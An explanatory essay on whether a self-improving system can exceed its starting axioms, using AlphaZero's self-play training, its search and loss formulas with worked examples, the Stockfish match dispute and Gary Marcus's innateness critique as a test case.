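# Superhuman play from the rules alone, and the argument that a system cannot exceed its axioms

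## The argument, and why a board game can test it

In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no games by human players. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, a method known as self-play, and became superhuman at all three games, meaning that it could beat the best humans in ordinary matches.

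The rules of chess already implied everything the program learned about chess. Its success therefore bears on the older question of whether a system can come to know more than it started with by reasoning alone, and if so, how far it can get before it stops.

Some people hold that it cannot, and that a machine which improves itself by its own reasoning must therefore stop soon. The argument has no settled name. "Axiom-ceiling argument" is a convenient label, because the thought behind it is that the starting assumptions, or axioms, put a ceiling on what the system can ever know. Step by step:

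1. A closed system takes in nothing after it starts, so it must derive whatever it comes to know from its starting assumptions.
2. A set of assumptions already contains whatever follows from it.
3. So a closed system can never know more than its starting assumptions contain.
4. A system whose knowledge cannot outgrow its starting assumptions will soon use up whatever improvement they allow.

Conclusion: a closed system's self-improvement must soon stop.

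Versions of this argument appear in quite different places. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects one from the theory of computation, which holds that no closed system can raise its own complexity, in one mathematical sense of the word, so an artificial mind needs a rich stream of observations to develop. He points out that more complexity in that sense need not bring more ability, since random digits would supply it.

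A current version of the argument concerns language models that write their own training questions and learn from their own answers. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that such a loop cannot gain information about the ability it is meant to acquire. They also ran a loop for fifteen rounds on a small model, treating its most frequent answer to each question as correct. Accuracy rose until the fourth round and later declined. Their proof assumes that the model receives no outside signal about the target, and they note that this would no longer hold if answers were checked against the truth.

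The rules of a board game decide who has won, so a program that applies them judges every finished game correctly. The axiom-ceiling argument applies to AlphaZero only if these rules count among the closed system's starting assumptions. It is fair to count them that way, and doing so makes it possible to test the argument with a game.

### Programs that ran out of steam

Much of the argument's appeal comes from experience. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a dictum with a fairly strong following among researchers in AI and cognitive science, who call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". The dictum drew on decades of learning programs that had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Those that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. People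 most often cited AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics, and Eurisko could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both started well and then stopped making progress. Hall finds it ironic that they became the standard examples, because they came closest to the kind of learning that everyone wanted.

Hall says they stopped at a "search-limited ceiling on complexity", and he sees the same ceiling in genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. As the structures under construction grow, the number of possible next steps grows much faster, and the program can no longer find the few worth taking. This explanation differs from the axiom-ceiling argument, and AM certainly had not exhausted elementary mathematics when it stopped.

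Hall argues against the dictum. He grants that the failures show many particular machines hit a limit, but the question that interests him is whether every possible machine must. By the reasoning behind the dictum, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He finds the scientific community the most compelling example, since it shows no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. That example is a weak reply to the axiom-ceiling argument, though, because scientists observe the world and premise 1 is about systems that do not. Mathematicians would be a better example, and they raise an old puzzle about premise 2.

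### The scandal of deduction

The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that no result of logical deduction goes "one iota" beyond the information in the initial assumptions. On his view, Pythagoras' theorem adds nothing objectively new to the postulates of geometry, although it may be new to the reader. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) explain the origin of this view in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. On the standard account, a statement is informative because it rules out possibilities, and a less probable statement rules out more. A statement P with probability Pr(P) carries −log Pr(P) bits of information. For any valid inference, the sentence "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is a logical truth, so its probability is 1 and it carries −log 1 = 0 bits. The conclusion adds no information because the premises already rule out every possibility that it rules out.

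The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a scandal. If deduction yields no new information, he asked, "what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?" The philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out the absurd consequence that anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would already know all its theorems, and mathematicians would only be writing down what they knew.

Hempel answered that theorems can be psychologically new. D'Agostino and Floridi reply that the difficulty is computational rather than psychological. Computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for deciding whether a formula is a logical truth, even in the simplest logic, that of "and", "or" and "not". If they are right, some premises "contain" a conclusion even though no practical procedure could ever show that they do. Hintikka had proposed measuring depth information, which deduction never increases,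 and surface information, which it can increase. Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, rejects using that distinction to measure what a deduction yields, but agrees with Hintikka that standard information theory has no account of it.

D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade inferences by their use of what they call virtual information, which consists of suppositions that the premises do not contain but that the reasoner must temporarily make to reach the conclusion. The more deeply these suppositions nest, the more computation the reasoning takes. Players reason this way when they look ahead in a game. A player supposes that she makes a certain move, then supposes a reply from her opponent, sees that she would lose, and concludes that she should not make the move.

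The same puzzle arises for computers. Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, asks why anyone bothers to compute when the program and its input already imply the output. He warns against answering too quickly that computing is hard work, because that doesn't explain what the work achieves. He suggests that someone who has a program and its input knows the output implicitly, and that running the program makes this knowledge explicit, using a measurable number of steps and amount of memory. He offers this as a starting point and says a full theory is still missing.

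Philosophers still disagree about how to measure what a deduction yields, but nobody in this debate denies that people learn things from proofs. That is reason enough to question the claim that axioms "contain" their consequences.

### Two limits under one word

In premise 2, "contain" means "imply", so the premise is true, and so is step 3. The problem is step 4, which is plausible only if the system already has everything its assumptions imply, or could get it with very little effort. Turing (1950) thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that when a mind has a fact, it immediately has all the fact's consequences too. He added that people who assume this go on to see no merit in merely working out consequences.

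A system that reasons from a set of assumptions is limited in two ways. It can't derive anything outside their deductive closure, which is everything that follows from them, whether or not anyone has worked it out. It is also limited by the computation needed to find a particular consequence.

*Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity* (2026) has a compact way of writing part of this down. Let B be the assumptions, and let T(B) be B together with everything that one round of applying the rules of inference adds to it. The closure of B is then what accumulates if the rounds go on for ever:

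Cn(B) = B ∪ T(B) ∪ T(T(B)) ∪ …

A statement's derivation depth is the number of the first round in which it appears. From the same assumptions, a reasoner with unlimited rounds derives the whole closure, while one limited to ten rounds derives only the statements at depth ten or less.

Depth only partly determines how much work a search takes, because a single round can add an astronomical number of statements, nearly all of them useless. The work also depends on how many statements a reasoner examines before it reaches the one it needs, and so on how well it chooses. Turing also wrote that a logical system permits a great many next steps at every stage, and that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", where both are sound.

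Once these limits are separated, people who seem to be on opposite sides disagree less than they appear to. The sceptics Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that there is no reason for a model to get better if it only learns to reproduce its own output. Yet they write that the conservation of information "sets a ceiling" but does not determine the method, and that limited resources determine which parts of the available information a system can reach. They add that in formal domains, axioms and proof checkers can supply the standard for telling better from worse. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper without experiments, Schaul (2024) argues that a closed system can improve vastly beyond its initial knowledge if it has feedback that stays true to the goal,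 broad enough coverage of the situations that matter, and enough computing resources. Self-play is one of his model cases, since the winner is known at the end of each game. Neither paper supports the "soon" in step 4.

### Rules that settle everything

A board game is useful for showing how the two limits differ, because its assumptions fit on a page and its closure includes who should win from every position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaZero as a puzzle because simple rules and a simple training procedure produce a large network that plays better than any human.

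The definite answers exist in any two-player game that must end within a limited number of moves, involves no dice or shuffled cards, and has no hidden information. The rules give the result of every finished game. In a position where every legal move ends the game, the player to move can compare the results and choose the best, so that position has a definite value too. The same reasoning then applies to positions whose successors all have values, and because the game must end, it eventually reaches the opening position. Mathematicians call this backward induction.

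A small case shows all of it. Seven counters lie in a heap. Two players take turns, each removes one or two counters, and whoever takes the last one wins. Start from the empty heap and work up:

| Counters left | If the mover takes one | If the mover takes two | Value for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Loss: the opponent has just taken the last counter |
| 1 | Opponent faces 0, a loss | – | Win, by taking one |
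| 2 | Opponent faces 1, a win | Opponent faces 0, a loss | Win, by taking two |
| 3 | Opponent faces 2, a win | Opponent faces 1, a win | Loss |
| 4 | Opponent faces 3, a loss | Opponent faces 2, a win | Win, by taking one |
| 5 | Opponent faces 4, a win | Opponent faces 3, a loss | Win, by taking two |
| 6 | Opponent faces 5, a win | Opponent faces 4, a win | Loss |
| 7 | Opponent faces 6, a loss | Opponent faces 5, a win | Win, by taking one |

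The first player wins by taking one counter and leaving six. Whenever the opponent then takes one, the first player takes two, and vice versa, so the opponent faces three counters and finally none. The table also shows that the player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of three. The rules imply this pattern although the number three appears nowhere in them, and most people do not know the pattern when they first hear the rules.

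The example also shows that methods derived from the same rules can reach the same answer with very different amounts of work. A program that plays out every possible game goes through 21 games from seven counters and about 300 trillion from seventy. For seventy counters, a program that fills in a table like the one above needs seventy-one short rows. Someone who has noticed the pattern divides seventy by three, finds a remainder of one, and takes one counter.

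The program needs hardly any change to handle chess. The rules of chess replace the rules of the heap, and a draw joins win and loss as a possible value. The program takes a position and checks whether the game is over. If it is, the program returns the result. If not, it runs itself on every position that a legal move can produce and returns the best of the values for the player to move. Every chess game must end, because the rules declare a draw after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the number of possible captures and pawn moves is limited. A "position" must therefore include the running counts on which the drawing rules depend. A competent programmer could write the program in an afternoon, and it would not need much memory, since it follows one line of play at a time.

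With unlimited time, this program would play chess perfectly, always securing the best result that the rules allow against any opponent. In practice, it would never choose its first move, because there are far too many continuations to search. It contains no chess knowledge beyond the rules. With enough time to search, it could go from what a beginner knows after learning the moves to perfect play without any further knowledge.

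Lipton and Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, a blog post written less than two weeks after the AlphaZero announcement, put the point in a mathematician's terms. They suggest treating a claim such as "White can win in 15 moves" as a theorem that awaits a proof. The proof would be a tree. At each of White's turns it names one move, and at each of Black's turns it covers every legal reply, until every branch ends in checkmate. The theorem is a short sentence about one position, but if Black had thirty replies each time, fourteen Black turns would give 30¹⁴ branches, or about 5 × 10²⁰. (In a real forced win Black usually has far fewer.)

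Lipton and Regan then compare ways of searching as if they were rival systems of logic. The traditional chess program uses alpha-beta search, which works through the tree but skips branches that cannot change the answer. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which uses estimates to choose which continuations to explore, and favours those that turn out well. They ask which is the more powerful and reliable guide to the truth, which is a practical question. However, a finished alpha-beta search down to checkmate is a proof, while a favourable estimate is only evidence. Even so, the rules already determine whether White can force a win, which is what the estimate is about.

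### What each limit predicts

Deductive closure limits a learner given only the rules to perfect play. However long it trains, it will never force a win from a position that the rules make a draw. This limit doesn't determine how well the learner will play, since it is compatible with both a beginner's play and a perfect player's. Human masters have the same limit. Books, teachers and centuries of tournaments have greatly helped them search the consequences of the rules, but have not added any new ones.

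If the limit on play is the computation that search requires, we can make more definite predictions. Playing strength should rise with more computation and with better ways of choosing what to examine, even though the rules stay the same. Further gains should take more computation as the easier consequences of the rules run out. In a game as large as chess or Go, the learner should still fall short of perfect play. Its remaining errors should be in parts of the game that its search seldom visited, and an exhaustive table or a hostile opponent could expose them.

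If the axiom-ceiling argument is right, a learner given only a page of rules should level off quickly, because the rules contain little information. It should presumably stop below the level of people, who have had centuries of practice, and more computation should not help. A single training run that levels off would not confirm this, because a network of fixed size may level off for other reasons. Stronger evidence for the argument would be learners with very different methods and amounts of computation all stopping at the same strength, well short of perfect play. If strength keeps increasing while the rules stay the same, step 4 is false for these games, even though step 3 remains true.

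## How AlphaZero learns, and what it was given besides the rules

AlphaZero examines only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play, using a neural network to choose which ones. Each search produces examples that the network learns from, and a better network improves later searches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that announced the program, describes this loop for chess, shogi and Go.

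### From a position to a move

AlphaZero's network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is a position. The output is a probability for each possible move, together with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. In symbols:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p is the list of move probabilities, and v is the value. The weights start out random, so p and v contain no information about chess, and the program plays more or less at random.

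AlphaZero plays both sides of every training game. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree that earlier simulations built. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position and the neural network evaluates it once. The program then passes the value back along the path, reversing its sign at each move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact result under the rules instead of an estimate.

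The rule for choosing the path comes from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In each position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that followed move a from position s.
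- Σ N(s, b) is the sum of those counts over all legal moves b in that position.
- Q(s, a) is the average of the evaluations that came back from those simulations, as seen by the player to move. It is zero for a move without visits.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to move a when s entered the tree.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried.

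Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and shrinks its bonus, while the bonuses of the other moves slowly grow. The search therefore still tries moves that look bad occasionally.

### A small search by hand

Suppose a player has three legal moves and c is 2. Move A captures a pawn, and the network gives it a probability of 0.50. Moves B and C get 0.35 and 0.15. On the first simulation no move has any visits, so all three scores are zero. Suppose the program breaks the tie by choosing the move with the highest probability. The evaluations in this table are invented, but the scores are calculated from the formula.

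| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Evaluation | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | −0.7 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.42 | B | +0.4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.52 | B | +0.4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.60 | B | +0.4 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.67 | B | +0.4 | 2, 4, 0 |
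| 7 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 | B | +0.4 | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | C | −0.2 | 2, 5, 1 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.22 | A | −0.2 | 3, 5, 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | B | +0.4 | 3, 6, 1 |

The first simulation stops right after the pawn capture, where the position looks good. The second goes one move deeper and finds a reply that wins a knight. The average for A falls to (0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.2, so its score before the third simulation is −0.2 + 2 × 0.50 × √2/3 = 0.27. B has no visits yet and scores 0 + 2 × 0.35 × √2/1 = 0.99. B's evaluations stay good, and it receives most of the visits. By the eighth simulation, the bonus for C is large enough that the search tries it once, and in the ninth the search tries A again.

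The program then converts the visit counts into a list of probabilities, π. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1, the probabilities are the shares of the visits: 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. With τ = 0.5, B's probability rises to about 0.78, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. In training, AlphaZero picks its moves at random in proportion to the visits, so that its games differ. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

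The network preferred A and the search prefers B. That difference is what the network can learn from this position.

### From a game to a better network

When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the result, z, which is again −1, 0 or +1. For every position in the game it stores the search probabilities π and the result z as seen by the player who was to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce an error measure, which researchers call the loss:

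loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second part sums over the legal moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. The last part is a small constant λ times ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the weights θ. It discourages very large weights, which helps stop the network from merely memorising its examples.

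Suppose the network valued the position above at 0.1 and the player went on to win. The first part of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.3 log 0.50 + 0.6 log 0.35 + 0.1 log 0.15), or about 1.03. It would fall to 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, averaged over a batch of 4,096 positions, so one example changes the network only a little.

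A game's result is a crude label for any single position in it, because a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later. But the prediction that minimises squared error over many similar positions is their average result, so most of the luck cancels out.

The improved network then guides the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network first had to play 400 games against the best one so far, and it replaced that network in generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent. AlphaZero has no such test. It continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version.

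### Why the search usually improves on the network

The network evaluates a position in one pass, while the search evaluates positions several moves later, which are often easier because a capture has already happened or the game is over. For example, a random network may miss a checkmate in one move. Once a simulation tries the mating move, the result under the rules is +1, as it is on every later visit, so the search visits that move more often. Training raises the probability of such moves and the value of the positions just before them. A search that starts one move earlier can then use those better values. Correct evaluations spread backwards from the end of the game, much as they do in the table for the heap of counters, although the network's evaluations are estimates rather than proofs.

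Averaging over a large search tree also helps, because the network's errors tend to cancel out, as Silver and colleagues point out in the preprint. Alpha-beta search instead takes the best or worst value at each step, so a single large error by the network can carry through to its evaluation of the current position.

Search doesn't guarantee a better move than the network would choose alone. In the worked example, the only evidence against A is initially one evaluation of −0.7. If the network was wrong about that position, ten simulations may well have turned the player away from the best move. With 800 simulations, the search has more chances to find such a mistake. The AlphaGo Zero paper says only that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the network alone.

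The loop depends on this advantage. If the search always returned the network's own probabilities, π would equal p, and the second part of the loss would already be as small as it could be. The network could still learn from the game results, and better values would usually let the next search correct p. But once the values also matched the results of play at that level, the network would have nothing left to learn. If the search were worse than the network, the network would learn to copy the search's mistakes. Wang and colleagues' language-model loop, which eventually got worse, had neither a look-ahead search nor a referee.

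Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results are little help in telling the beginner's better moves from the worse ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, explains that whatever a program discovers in self-play, its opponent immediately uses against it.

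### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Self-play is much older than DeepMind. As Quanta Magazine recounts, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly by playing against another version of itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used self-play to train a backgammon program to expert level. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveling the Playing Field* that Tesauro's program lost a forty-game series against a former world champion by a single point.

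Programs took longer to master Go. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on these methods, that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years and that experts expected grandmaster play to be at least a decade away. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, had made Go programs much stronger. Neural networks had a reputation for being too slow and inaccurate for games.

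DeepMind's AlphaGo combined the two. One of its networks first learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and self-play then refined it. To judge a position, AlphaGo used a second network and rollouts, in which it quickly played the game out to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. Like the earlier version, it had started from human games, and it used input features that people had designed for Go.

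AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, dropped the human games, the designed features and the rollouts, and merged the two networks into one. It trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second AlphaGo Zero with a larger network trained for forty days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the program that beat Fan Hui played on 176 graphics processors, the one that beat Lee Sedol on 48 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks), and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero on four TPUs each.

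AlphaZero followed in December. Rotating or mirroring a Go position changes nothing that matters, and AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to make eight training examples from each position. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so DeepMind removed the step. It also changed the value from a probability of winning to an expected result, which allows for draws. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and using nearly the same settings across games.

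*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported new matches and further details in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero played chess against Stockfish, which had won a major computer championship in 2016. It played shogi against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

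| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 preprint | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time, 2018 paper | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| AlphaZero's results in 2017, 100 games each | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| AlphaZero's results in 2018 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |

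AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, as newspapers widely reported, but it trained on a very large installation. Some 5,000 TPUs played the training games while others (64 according to the preprint, 16 according to the *Science* paper) adjusted the network. Over the full nine hours of chess training, the 5,000 chips alone did 45,000 chip-hours of work, or about five years for a single chip. The network processed almost three billion positions, counting repeats, in 700,000 training steps. Silver and colleagues also report that separate training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on a lucky start.

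### The dispute over Stockfish

The 2017 match drew immediate complaints. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, said the result meant little because of the conditions. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its methods for spending extra time at critical moments. It ran on 64 processor threads, far more than anyone had properly tested, with only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already examined. The version was also a year old. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and developer of the rival program Komodo, thought the match would have been closer if both programs could have used an opening database. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. He was wrong about the match, in which AlphaZero used one machine with four TPUs, but his description would have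 been fair for the training.

DeepMind addressed most of these objections in the 2018 match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which let Stockfish manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship, with 32 gigabytes of memory. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero scored 57 per cent, counting a draw as half a point, down from 64 per cent in 2017. Its lead on the Elo scale, where rating differences predict scores, shrank from about 100 points to about 50. The objections may therefore have had some substance, but they did not account for AlphaZero's win. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

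Nobody could settle the question of equal hardware, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero depends on chips of that kind. Kaufman expected that the newest Stockfish would probably beat AlphaZero by the time the *Science* paper appeared, but DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not check. This matters little for the axiom-ceiling argument. Neither paper reports a match against people, and the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess rests on its victories over Stockfish. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player, so the claim would hold whether AlphaZero led it by 50 Elo points or not at all.

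Other programmers soon rebuilt the method. Facebook researchers published an open Go program of this type that won all 20 of its games against top professionals. In chess, volunteers lent their computers to train Leela Chess Zero, which for some time was roughly as strong as Stockfish. Stockfish has since pulled ahead, after adding a small neural network to its alpha-beta search, but Leela remains one of the strongest chess programs. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, has become the standard open Go program, and volunteers have continued to train it for years. It also learns from self-play, but Wu gave it some Go-specific help, such as information about sequences of forced captures, so it is a less pure case of learning from the rules alone than AlphaZero.

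### What people supplied

The 2017 preprint says that AlphaZero had no knowledge of chess "except the game rules", but its appendix lists other things the programmers put in, and its description of the method includes more.

- People wrote an exact simulator. The program holds the rules as working code that gives the legal moves, the next position and the result without ever making a mistake, and it consults this code throughout the search. (DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to search without it.) For Go, DeepMind chose a version of the scoring rules that gives a definite result even if a game stops early, because the scoring that people use may not.
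- They designed an encoding of the board and the moves. A chess position enters the network as 119 grids of 64 squares, which show where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions and record such things as castling rights and repetitions. Another 73 grids cover 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program strikes out the illegal ones.
- They chose a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board. A pattern that the network learns in one corner is then available everywhere.
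- They supplied the whole tree search, including the formula for choosing moves and the averaging of values. AlphaZero learned none of this.
- They added exploration noise. In training, the program mixes random numbers into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that every move has some chance of a try. DeepMind scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.
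- They set a maximum length for training games. Chess and shogi games that exceeded it counted as draws.
- They tuned the settings. For AlphaGo Zero, an automatic procedure had adjusted the search to give the best results in self-play at Go, and AlphaZero reused those settings for all three games.
- They paid for and built the hardware.

Some of these items are dispensable. When the programmers replaced the grids for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, the final strength was almost identical, though training was a little slower. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetries of the Go board to get eight times as much training data, and AlphaZero beat it without them. The simulator and the tree search are harder to do without, and critics concentrated on the search.

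### Marcus's objection

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argues that DeepMind should not have described its programs as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. He treats what a mind can do as a function of its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge, and only a minimal algorithm, such as one that adjusts weights in response to reward. AlphaZero starts with a sophisticated search, a network whose structure suits patterns on a board, and a complete set of rules.

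He adds that most of the AlphaGo Zero team, who made these choices, were deeply familiar with Go. Ten members had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one was Fan Hui, the champion it had beaten. The decision to include the board symmetries for Go but not for chess also drew on human knowledge of the two games.

Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games. That program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick movements, but no rules and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate. He suspects, without direct evidence, that DeepMind tried it on Go, failed and didn't report the failure. If he is right that the Atari program could not have mastered Go, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength must come from the extra structure that people built in. He concludes that AlphaGo Zero demonstrates "the power of building in the right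 stuff to begin with".

He also notes that the built-in material is narrow. A person can learn the rules of a new game, or play Go on a board of a different size, while AlphaZero needs a programmer to supply the new rules and may need to retrain from scratch. Canaan and colleagues repeat this point in their review and add that people can learn the idea of searching ahead, but AlphaZero cannot learn it.

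Marcus is right that "blank slate" is the wrong description. But the important question for the axiom-ceiling argument is whether AlphaZero's builders gave it knowledge of how to play well, and the list contains very little of that. The Stockfish of the time, by comparison, had values for the pieces and measures of pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. It also had rules of thumb for deciding which moves to examine more deeply, a book of openings, and tables of perfect play for endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero used none of these. Its builders did not tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn, or that a king in the middle of the board is in danger.

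The same machinery served three different games. Silver and colleagues concede in the preprint that the network's structure fits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its rank. If the machinery had contained much expertise about Go, it should have been a poor starting point for chess.

AlphaZero's play before training is even better evidence. The program already had the simulator, the encoding, the convolutional network, the tree search, the noise and the tuned settings, yet it played like a beginner choosing legal moves at random. Only the weights changed after that, so the improvement that let it beat Stockfish must have come from training.

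Marcus could accept all of this, since he claims, very plausibly, that training would have failed or taken far longer without the right machinery. Better search greatly helps a player limited by the work of finding the rules' consequences, but not one limited by the closure of the rules, so his point fits well with the view that the work of searching holds a learner back. It also means that the starting assumptions in this test are the rules and a method for exploring them. Together these still take only a modest amount of code, and they stayed fixed while the program's strength rose enormously, contrary to step 4 of the argument.

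His objection does limit what AlphaZero can show about machines that improve themselves. People developed tree search and neural network training over decades, with many failures, and AlphaZero added nothing to those methods. Training improved its weights but did not change the formula that chose its moves or the procedure that adjusted the weights. Lenat's Eurisko was more ambitious in that respect, because it could revise its own rules of thumb.

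## What it found that people with the same rules had missed

Chess players have had essentially the same rules for about five centuries, and Go players for much longer. If AlphaZero found good moves that all of them had overlooked, the rules already implied those moves, and people missed them because they hadn't searched enough rather than because they lacked axioms. But AlphaZero might only have played familiar ideas with fewer mistakes. One way to find out is to show strong players its discoveries and see whether they can use them without any new rules.

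### Human games compared with self-play

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It learned to predict the players' moves and the winner, without ever playing against itself. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
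|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games for 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, trained by self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A program that learns to choose the most likely human move also learns common human mistakes.

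The self-play networks still matched the professionals' moves about half the time, on a board with 361 points, without having seen any human games. So professionals had already found many of the same moves. The figures for predicting the winner also favour self-play, despite a sentence in the manuscript to the contrary, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training the human-trained network, to stop it from memorising them.

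The experiment shows that imitation alone is worse than self-play, but not that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Master started from human games and lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed features and rollouts, so the human games may not have been why it lost.

### Openings it took up and dropped

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After nineteen, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. During training it rediscovered five common joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner. At ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often was weak. At 47 hours, it most often played an invasion that is also common among professionals, and it later favoured a new variation of that invasion.

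AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

In chess, AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings and played each frequently in self-play, according to the AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) follows this process over a million training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007, is a co-author. For about 25,000 steps, the network gave White's twenty possible first moves roughly equal probability. Over the next 30,000 or so, it adopted the two traditional favourites, moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. When both players had moved their king's pawns, it briefly took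 up moving the queen's pawn as well, then switched to bringing out the king's knight, the usual human choice.

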